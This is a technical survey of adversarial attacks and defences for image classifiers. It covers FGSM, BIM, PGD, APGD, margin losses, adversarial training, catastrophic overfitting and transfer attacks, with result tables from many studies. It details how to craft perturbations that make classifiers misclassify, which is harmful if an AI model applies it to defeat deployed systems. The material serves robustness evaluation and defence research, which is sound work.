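A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues note that people can still easily read the perturbed MNIST digits despite the large budget. The CIFAR-10 budget is about a fifth of a standard deviation of the preprocessed pixel values.

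The deep MNIST network still correctly classified 10.6% of the digits perturbed with FGSM. This result doesn't show whether another attack could have made the network misclassify those digits, because FGSM isn't guaranteed to find the best perturbation for a deep network.

### FGSM and BIM on ImageNet

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM with BIM at budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. They attacked Inception v3, an undefended Google image classifier, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct class is among the five highest.

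FGSM halved top-1 accuracy at the smallest budgets. Raising ε to 32 made little further difference, but beyond that accuracy fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128. By then people could not recognise the images either, so these successes are hardly adversarial examples in the usual sense. BIM did better than FGSM at budgets below about ε = 48 but stopped improving as ε grew further, even though the step-count rule gave it 132 steps at ε = 128.

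*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives exact figures for the smaller budgets. The table shows top-1 accuracy on an undefended Inception v3. The last attack, the iterative targeted one, uses BIM's steps but targets the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

| ε | Steps in iterative attacks | FGSM | BIM | Iterative least-likely class |
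|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 40.7% | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 5 | 39.0% | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 10 | 37.9% | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 20 | 36.7% | 25.9% | 0.7% |

The FGSM figures come from a network that was trained for fewer steps and was 1.5 points less accurate on clean images, so the comparison between columns is slightly inexact. BIM lowers accuracy by about ten points more than FGSM throughout, but its effect also levels off. Accuracy falls by only 2.2 points between ε = 4 and ε = 16, although the perturbation budget and the number of steps both quadruple.

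At ε = 16, BIM left a quarter of the images correctly classified, while the targeted attack left 0.7%. The two attacks had the same budget, step size and number of steps, and differed only in their loss. At least 97% of the images that withstood BIM therefore had adversarial examples within the budget, though a tester who had run only BIM might have concluded that they were robust.

### What extra queries buy on a defended model

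Undefended models are often so easy to fool that the stronger attacks can't be told apart. The ordinary MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM alone, which left PGD little room to lower it further. Their main results from 2017 concern networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated against it as it trains. The perturbation budgets are 0.3 for MNIST on the 0–1 scale and 8 for CIFAR-10 on the 0–255 scale. The last column divides each fall in accuracy by the number of queries added since the row above.

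| Dataset | Attack | Queries per image | Accuracy | Points lost per added query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 0 | 98.8% | |
| MNIST | FGSM | 2 | 95.6% | 1.6 |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 80 | 93.2% | 0.03 |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | 200 | 91.8% | 0.01 |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 1,600 | 90.4% | 0.001 |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 4,000 | 89.3% | 0.0005 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0 | 87.3% | |
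| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 2 | 56.1% | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 14 | 50.0% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 40 | 45.8% | 0.2 |

On MNIST, the benefit of each extra query falls by a factor of thousands. The later rows still matter, because a tester who stopped at FGSM would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 6.3 points on MNIST and 10.3 on CIFAR-10.

FGSM accounts for three-quarters of the total fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only a third on MNIST. The linear estimate would predict this difference, since one step should do worse as ε grows and the MNIST budget is nearly ten times as large. But the two networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

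The MNIST figures also roughly separate the effect of more steps from that of more restarts. Going from 40 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with one start and by 1.1 with twenty. Going from one start to twenty lowered it by 2.8 points with 40 steps and by 2.5 with 100. The extra restarts therefore lowered accuracy more, but they multiplied the computation by 20, while the extra steps multiplied it by 2.5. The table has no single run of 800 steps to compare with twenty runs of 40, so it doesn't show which is the better use of 1,600 queries.

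### One hundred thousand restarts

Twenty starts did better than one, and a much larger number might do better still. To test this, Mądry and colleagues chose five test images from each dataset and attacked both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, running PGD from each of 100,000 random starts until the loss stopped rising.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" found that PGD runs ended at widely separated points with similar losses. Along the straight line between two of these points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point, which suggests many separate peaks of similar height. The peaks were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

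Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack (one that relies only on gradients) can find much better maxima than PGD. If they are right, a network robust to PGD should be robust to all first-order attacks. They compared this to modern cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with a realistic amount of computing power. Almost all optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods, so such a guarantee would cover most practical attacks.

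Twenty starts lowered MNIST accuracy by more than two points even though the losses barely varied, probably because some images end up close to the decision boundary. A slightly higher loss can push these into the wrong class but doesn't change how most images are classified.

The experiment could not exclude isolated higher peaks. If a share q of all starting points leads to such a peak, the chance that 100,000 starts all miss it is

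$$(1-q)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-100{,}000\,q}$$

which is 5% when q is about 3 in 100,000. A peak with a smaller catchment than that could easily go unnoticed. In high dimensions, a region can be wide in every direction and still be far smaller than this. One that spans 99% of the allowed range for each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values fills only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 parts in 100 trillion, of the box. The experiment also covered only ten images, one loss function and one way of climbing.

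*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) later introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), a different way to maximize the same loss. APGD also uses only gradients, but it starts with a very large step size of 2ε. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. Croce and Hein compared it with a version of PGD that adds part of the previous move to each step as momentum. They ran this version for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, on targets that included Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. PGD's loss tended to level off at every step size, and APGD reached a higher loss in every case.

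A first-order method could therefore find better maxima. Whether this refutes the conjecture depends on what counts as "significantly better", which Mądry and colleagues didn't define. In practice the difference was modest. Across 43 defended models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under a strong fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD.

### When the step size matters more than the name

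*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) reports results that appear to favour PGD over BIM. The paper studies batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch of images. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, a network without these layers kept 31.3% accuracy under BIM and 27.1% under PGD. A network with them kept about 15% and 10% respectively.

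However, their PGD code switches the random start off, which makes it BIM. Both attacks took 20 steps, with the same budget and the same cost of 40 queries. The stated difference is that "BIM" used steps of ε/20 and "PGD" used steps of ε/10. (The two also came from separate implementations, so some small unreported difference is possible.)

An attack's reach, the furthest any pixel can move, is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With 20 steps of ε/20, the reach is exactly ε, so a pixel can change by the full ε allowed only if every step goes in the same direction. With 20 steps of ε/10, it can still do so if five steps go in the opposite direction. Doubling the reach lowered accuracy by 4.2 points with no extra queries.

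Galloway and colleagues also compared two attacks with the same total reach (number of steps times step size). On a deeper CIFAR-10 network, 20 steps of ε/10 left 28.9% accuracy and 40 steps of ε/20 left 28.5%. Doubling the computation lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, with an uncertainty of 0.5.

An iterative attack can even be weaker than FGSM if its reach is less than ε. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested a small undefended network that separates malicious from harmless internet traffic. Its inputs are numerical features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. They scored each attack by the network's average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3, so a lower score means a stronger attack. PGD always took ten steps.

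| Attack | Reach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | 0.713 |
| PGD, steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, steps of 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.761 |
| PGD, steps of 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.724 |
| PGD, steps of 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.679 |
| PGD, steps of 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.674 |

PGD overtakes FGSM only once its reach exceeds the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarev instead attribute the effect to repeated clipping at small budgets and consider it specific to tabular data scaled in this way. But their account treats ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.30, when they add up to 0.10. At the largest budget, the attack could therefore use only a third of what it was allowed, and the same would happen with images. They recommend a step size of ε divided by the number of steps, but this lets the attack reach ε only if every step goes in the same direction, a limitation that Galloway and colleagues' BIM also had.

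A common step size now is 2.5ε/K for K steps. The steps can then cover a total distance of 2.5ε, which is more than enough to cross the allowed range from one edge to the other. *The Shape of Events* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses this rule with ten steps, which gives a step size of ε/4. When Croce and Hein compared ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on the 43 models, ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest accuracy.

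No fixed step size was best for every model, though. An extreme step of 2ε worked best on some models with gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients point the attack in the wrong direction. A tester can reduce the risk of a poor choice by running several settings and keeping the best result for each image. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) does this with steps of ε/4 and ε/10, and also keeps the one-step perturbation as a candidate. By the paper's own measure of success, the combined attack is therefore always at least as strong as the one-step attack alone.

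### Steps and restarts on current models

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent test of long PGD runs in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. They attacked 12 defended models from RobustBench with up to 1,000 steps per image and a step size of ε/4. They used the usual budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. Their main runs start at the unperturbed image, so they also count as BIM by the usual definition.

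Successful attacks nearly always took few steps. The median was three steps on 11 of the models and two on the other, and the means ranged from about 3 to 8. The median was also three on an undefended ImageNet model. The defences therefore reduced how often the attack succeeded much more than they slowed it when it did succeed.

*The Shape of Events* also suggests that weak models take little computation to attack. Its ten-step PGD uses 20 queries, and the accuracy of all its ImageNet models collapsed at perturbation budgets above 1/255.

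*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded the step at which 20-step PGD first succeeded on each image. With ε = 0.1, a model with ordinary training usually failed after the first step. A model adversarially trained at that budget failed at steps that varied widely between images, and one adversarially trained at ε = 0.2 often withstood all 20. The two adversarially trained models had similar average loss curves, so a tester who looked only at the loss could have missed the difference between them.

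Most of the computation in a long run goes to images on which the attack never succeeds. Doldo and colleagues found that on these surviving images the attack often enters a cycle. Each step depends only on the current image, so if the attack returns to an earlier image, it repeats the same sequence forever. Typically a pixel at the edge of the budget moves inwards, the gradient changes sign, and the next step moves the pixel back. On eight of the 12 models, the median surviving image entered a cycle after between 33 and 88 steps. On two CIFAR-100 models, more than half of the surviving images had not entered one after 1,000 steps.

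Once a cycle begins, further steps can't change the result, so the tester can stop. Doldo and colleagues used this rule to cut the number of steps by about 90% or more on those eight models without changing the measured accuracy. Stopping as soon as an attack succeeds also saves computation, but they report that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries runs every step regardless.

Their results also show that the later steps achieve little. On the seven CIFAR models, going from 500 steps to 1,000 lowered measured robust accuracy by at most 0.09 points. Jumping to a new random start whenever a cycle appeared, within a total of 500 steps, lowered it by at most 0.34 points. *MemLoss* (2025) reports the same pattern for another defended CIFAR-10 model, which kept 52.23% accuracy after 40 steps and 52.13% after 200. Additional restarts made only a nominal difference.

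One restart may be enough for ranking models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates* ran ten-step PGD on 20 models with one restart and with five, and the two rankings had a correlation above 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. This doesn't show that either attack measured robust accuracy correctly, since an attack that overestimates it by the same amount for every model would still rank the models correctly.

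A long PGD run that has stopped improving can still fall well short of what a combination of attacks achieves. Doldo and colleagues compared their PGD results with RobustBench's scores, which come from such a combination and take more computation. On ImageNet, PGD came within one percentage point of those scores on all but one model. The gap was up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100. For many of these images, more steps of the same kind provably could not have closed the gap.

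Doldo and colleagues also conclude that plain PGD is often stronger than APGD, contrary to Croce and Hein. Their evidence is doubtful. On three of the seven CIFAR models, the two attacks came within 1.3 points of each other. On the other four, APGD left accuracy 7 to 11 points higher than PGD did (69.35% against 62.02% on one CIFAR-10 model). Croce and Hein had found APGD better than the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models, and worse mostly where gradient masking favoured extreme steps. Doldo and colleagues ran existing APGD code without tuning it, and a few very large gaps look more like a problem with the set-up than a general weakness of APGD.

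### Changing the loss

If more steps and restarts don't help, the loss itself may be the problem. Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, however the rest is divided among the other classes. Suppose that one perturbation gives four classes the probabilities 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, and another gives them 0.45, 0.50, 0.03 and 0.02. If the first class is the true one, the losses are 0.92 and 0.80. PGD maximizes the loss, so it would select the first perturbation, even though only the second causes a misclassification.

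A margin loss avoids this by comparing the true class only with the highest-scoring wrong class. It usually subtracts the true class's logit from the wrong class's logit. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) subtract the probabilities instead, which gives −0.20 and 0.05 in the example and so ranks the second perturbation higher. They report that an attack using this loss consistently beat existing single attacks on leading RobustBench models.

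Cross-entropy can also leave the attack with no direction at all. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where z stands for the logits, p for the probabilities and y for the true class. If the model is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and every term nearly vanishes. Small gradients do no harm by themselves, because PGD uses only their signs. But a computer eventually rounds them to exactly zero, and then the pixel doesn't move.

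Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model from an earlier paper. Almost every component of its gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved very little. Dividing all the logits by a constant fixed the problem. This makes the model less confident without changing its predictions, so its apparent robustness had come partly from the scale of its outputs.

Vanishing gradients might also explain why the model in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment still classified a quarter of ImageNet images correctly under BIM. At ε = 16, top-1 accuracy was 25.9% and top-5 accuracy was 28.8%, so for nearly every image, BIM either failed to change the prediction or pushed the true class out of the top five. If BIM had only needed more steps, it would probably have left more images with the true class in second or third place. The targeted loss, by contrast, keeps a strong gradient when the model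 is confident, because the target class still has almost no probability. However, Kurakin and colleagues normally trained Inception v3 with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence, so gradients of exactly zero should have been rare, which counts against this explanation.

Several experiments have measured how much changing the loss strengthens attacks on defended models. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) used PGD with losses that target each wrong class in turn. They reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 88.36%, compared with 89.3% for an earlier attack that used 4,000 queries per image. They also reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from 45.8% to 44.03%.

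Switching the loss in Croce and Hein's PGD with momentum from cross-entropy to a margin loss lowered average robust accuracy on their 43 models from 54.84% to 50.42%. This drop is about five times the one from replacing PGD with APGD while keeping cross-entropy. The average includes some models with masked gradients, where cross-entropy does especially badly, so the benefit on a typical well-defended model is probably smaller.

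*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that switches between losses during a single run. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, the best single loss left 46.62% accuracy, and alternating between three losses left 44.50%. On two CIFAR-100 models, alternating strengthened the attack by about half a percentage point. The paper concludes that no loss is reliable on its own.

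These losses all use the same logits, so switching between them within a run adds no queries. A tester with 2,000 queries per image would probably find more errors by dividing them among several losses than by taking 1,000 steps on cross-entropy.

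## Training experiments: defending a model with one-step or multi-step attacks

Most of the defended models in the experiments above had undergone adversarial training, which attacks a network continually as it learns. A training program has to attack every image again each time it comes up, so the amount of computation per attack matters far more than it does for a tester, who attacks each image once and can use thousands of queries on it.

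### A minimisation around a maximisation

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the search for weights that keep the average loss low under the worst allowed perturbations. In practice, each training iteration attacks a batch of images using the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images, treating them as fixed.

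This ignores how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

The inexact maximum causes a more serious difficulty. Whatever attack the program uses,

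$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{attack}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Training lowers the left side but does not limit the right side. The network can reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by changing so that the attack misses adversarial examples that still exist.

### The cost of a batch

An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass per image. Each attack step adds another pair, so training with a K-step attack takes 2(K + 1) queries per image. For a batch of 128 images:

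| Training | Queries for the attack | Queries for the weight update | Total | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 256 | 256 | 1 |
| One-step | 256 | 256 | 512 | 2 |
| Seven-step | 1,792 | 256 | 2,048 | 8 |

Seven-step training takes four times as much computation as one-step training, and seven-eighths of that computation goes to the attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) measured a similar difference in training time in *Fast is better than free*. On CIFAR-10, an epoch (one pass through the training images) took 25 seconds with a one-step attack and 105 seconds with a seven-step attack.

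Restarts would multiply the computation again. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in them during training, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

### Early one-step training and label leaking

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on the average of two losses, one for clean MNIST digits and one for their FGSM versions. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, so the improvement came from the direction of the perturbations.

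The 17.9% error rate is weak evidence of how the network would handle stronger attacks, because it was both trained and tested against FGSM. In the same experiments, FGSM examples built on an ordinarily trained network caused the defended network to misclassify 19.6% of the digits, slightly more than examples built with its own gradients. FGSM therefore did not find the worst perturbations for the defended network, since an attack that did would have caused at least as many errors as the transferred examples.

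Kurakin and colleagues applied adversarial training to ImageNet in 2016, replacing half of each batch with one-step adversarial examples aimed at the least likely class. Their results at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale show that the resulting robustness was narrow.

| Attack | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One-step, least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
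| BIM | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |

A network trained with FGSM classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of the images that FGSM had perturbed at ε = 8. The attack failed, since it raised accuracy by 12 points instead of lowering it.

Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient and then makes one simple, predictable change, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. By their definition, a label leaks when the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. The effect disappeared when they used iterative attacks or attacks that didn't need the true label, and they advised against testing with FGSM in its usual form. They also noticed that training at one fixed ε made networks robust only at that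 ε, so they drew a random ε for each image.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training with iterative attacks but gained nothing. Mądry and colleagues succeeded a year later on smaller images. Their seven-step training on CIFAR-10 produced the 45.8% accuracy under PGD reported above. Network size was part of the explanation, as their smallest networks learned only to give the same answer for every image when trained against PGD.

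Mądry and colleagues also trained networks with FGSM. The networks trained at large budgets had no robustness to PGD and did poorly even on clean images. At smaller budgets, FGSM was a reasonable attack to train with. Mądry and colleagues also used the term "label leaking", but they meant any overfitting to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces.

### One-step training with a random start

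After these results, most researchers considered FGSM training useless against strong attacks. Wong and colleagues revived it in 2020 by starting each attack from a random point in the allowed region, taking one step of 1.25ε and clipping the result. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
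|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 min |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 min |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 min |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 min |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 min |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 min |

Wong and colleagues concluded that their method was as effective as PGD training. Its accuracy matched the figure Mądry and colleagues had published, but was 4.6 points lower than that of the seven-step run in Wong and colleagues' own table.

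Most of the speed-up came from changes other than the one-step attack. One-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, whereas the original PGD training code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, but that code trained a different network on an older schedule. With the same network and modern training techniques, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17 minutes. The one-step attack therefore accounts for a factor of about 2.8, and the other changes for a factor of nearly 300.

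On ImageNet, one-step training took 12 hours and gave 43.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255. Wong and colleagues also checked small MNIST networks by mathematical proof, which doesn't rely on any attack. At ε = 0.1, the proven robust accuracy was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training, so one-step training can produce real robustness.

### How the collapse happens

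The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, robustness to PGD disappears, often within a single epoch, while accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises. In robust overfitting, by contrast, robust accuracy on test images declines gradually.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse around epoch 23 of FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The last row gives the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

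| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, PGD had never reached a loss more than 5% above FGSM's. FGSM solved the inner problem almost as well as PGD because the loss was nearly linear within the budget, but the loss surface then became curved.

A made-up example shows why bending it satisfies the training program. Let t be the fraction of the full FGSM perturbation applied to an image, and suppose the loss is

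$$L(t) = 0.2 + 10\,t(1-t)$$

At the original image the loss is 0.2 and rising steeply, so FGSM takes its full step to t = 1, where the loss is again 0.2 and the network classifies the image correctly. PGD with steps a quarter as long reaches t = 0.5, where the loss is 2.7, high enough to guarantee an error with ten classes. FGSM training never uses the image at t = 0.5, so it doesn't lower the loss there.

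Real networks behave similarly. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM at other values of ε. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting", and Kurakin and colleagues had seen something similar when training with a fixed ε. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so a rising curve is evidence that the attack is failing.

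*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few training examples become "abnormal", meaning that the attack lowers their loss instead of raising it.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked catastrophic overfitting batch by batch. Over 200 to 300 batches, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed only after this drop, within about 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse, so a researcher watching only the usual training figures would have thought the run was improving.

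Pan also proposes that training doesn't undo the damage because the training loss is nearly flat between the robust and collapsed weights, so almost nothing pushes the weights back. A running average of the network's weights stayed robust throughout the event. When Pan moved in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while the network lost about 70% or more of its robust accuracy.

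Why networks drift this way is less settled. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. These accounts could both be true. Shallow networks can collapse too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced a collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, and traced it to a single filter that amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero restored most of the gradient alignment.

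### What the random start really does

Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by making the training examples more varied. FGSM from the original image changes every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD but moving every finished perturbation to a corner of the allowed region, where each pixel has changed by the full ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. Training therefore did not need varied perturbations within the region, at least when the attack found effective corners.

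They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and FGSM's linear estimate of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. Many pixels start on the side opposite the step's direction and never reach the edge of the allowed range. At ε = 8/255, the average ℓ2 length equals that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. They tested this explanation by training with plain FGSM at 7/255. With early stopping, the network kept 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% when trained with a random start and 36.4% when trained with plain FGSM at 8/255.

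If that is right, the random start should only raise the budget at which FGSM training fails. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest budget at which the training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was still zero at 10/255. The next table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD without early stopping, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Approximate cost (ordinary training = 1) | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
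|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 2 | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, two steps | 3 | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 6 | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 11 | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point differ. It prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, but roughly tripled the computation needed for FGSM training. At 8/255, adding a second attack step instead took less computation and gave slightly better results. At 16/255, two steps no longer reliably prevented the collapse. The results varied by 14 points around their 9.9% average, so some runs collapsed and others did not.

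The perturbation size at which one-step training still works also depends on the dataset. On SVHN, random-start training failed at 8/255. On ImageNet, even plain FGSM training worked at 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, random-start training failed while plain FGSM kept 20.6% robust accuracy, the opposite of the CIFAR-10 pattern, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat that experiment.

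### One-step training in 2026

One-step methods have improved a good deal since 2020. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods with the same network, schedule and data. This selection shows CIFAR-10 accuracies at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, the combination of attacks RobustBench uses for its scores.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
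| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM (random start from a wider range) | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 min |
| LIET (removes label information) | 50.0% | 43 min |
| PGD | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 min |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. These methods easily surpass the plain PGD row, but they also use weight averaging, so the last row, PGD with weight averaging, is the fairer comparison. LIET comes within half a point of that row and takes 37% as long.

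Pan's later method narrows the gap further. It resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, almost the same as for PGD training with weight averaging. Training took 1.05 hours instead of about two. Pan concedes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also can't rescue plain FGSM training, because the running average drifts too.

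A training method that works on CIFAR-10 may fail on other data. Teymourian and colleagues trained networks on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, and measured their accuracy under AutoAttack. Networks trained with N-FGSM ended with 1.9%, those trained with plain FGSM with 0.4%, and those trained with the team's own method, SORA, with 35.5%. SORA compares the gradient before the attack step with the gradient after it, which training already computes for the weight update, and shortens the next batch's step if the two disagree. It used the longest permitted step almost throughout training on CIFAR-10 but kept adjusting the step on PathMNIST. In one FGSM run, a closely related measure began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

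All of these runs are small compared with those that produce today's most robust models. Pan and Yao note that the leaders on public rankings increasingly train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. A single pass over 100 million images involves as many attacks as 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or twenty times the length of a benchmark run. Many of these models are also larger, so each query takes more computation. At this scale, the fourfold difference in computation between one-step and seven-step training matters a great deal, but so does the risk that a run will collapse late in training.

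### Why the training attack should not grade the model

A one-step attack is enough for training as long as the loss stays close to linear within the perturbation budget, since a single step then lands near the worst perturbation. The loss is likely to stay close to linear when the budget is small, and penalties or adaptive steps can help keep it that way when the budget is larger. The attack doesn't have to find the worst perturbation of every image, because training attacks each image dozens of times with different weights.

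A weak attack is a bigger problem in evaluation than in training, because an image is wrongly counted as robust if the attack misses an adversarial example. The network has also had the most opportunity to defeat the attack it was trained on by changing the shape of its loss surface. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, evaluating with FGSM would have given 86.7% accuracy for a network whose accuracy under PGD was zero.

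Adding a few steps may not fix this. Wong and colleagues suggested checking for collapse by running five-step PGD on a single batch, which worked in their experiments. But Pan's collapsed network scored 86% accuracy against three-step PGD and failed against ten-step PGD. The three steps were 2/255 each and covered only 6/255 of the 8/255 budget. The check was therefore limited by the total distance it covered as well as by its number of steps.

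Even ten-step PGD can overstate a network's robustness. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, three networks trained with ELLE, a one-step method that encourages local linearity, averaged 50.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Under AutoAttack they averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. For the spread to be that wide, one network must have had almost no robust accuracy left, yet none can have scored below 45% under ten-step PGD. The benchmark had used ten-step PGD to choose which version of each network to keep, so testing with it again would not have revealed the failure.

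## Transfer experiments: attacking a model through a substitute

In nearly all the experiments so far, the attack used the target model's own gradients. A transfer attack uses a substitute's gradients instead, and this changes the ranking of the attacks. BIM easily beats FGSM on the model whose gradients it uses, but often does worse than FGSM on other models.

### Why one model's adversarial examples fool another

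Dong and colleagues attribute transfer to the similar decision boundaries that different models learn around the same image. If the boundaries are similar, the gradients should partly agree, and even slight agreement is useful to an attacker. Let g be the substitute's gradient and h the target's. By the linear estimate, an FGSM step on the substitute changes the target's loss by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i h_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = (2p-1)\,\varepsilon\,\|h\|_1$$

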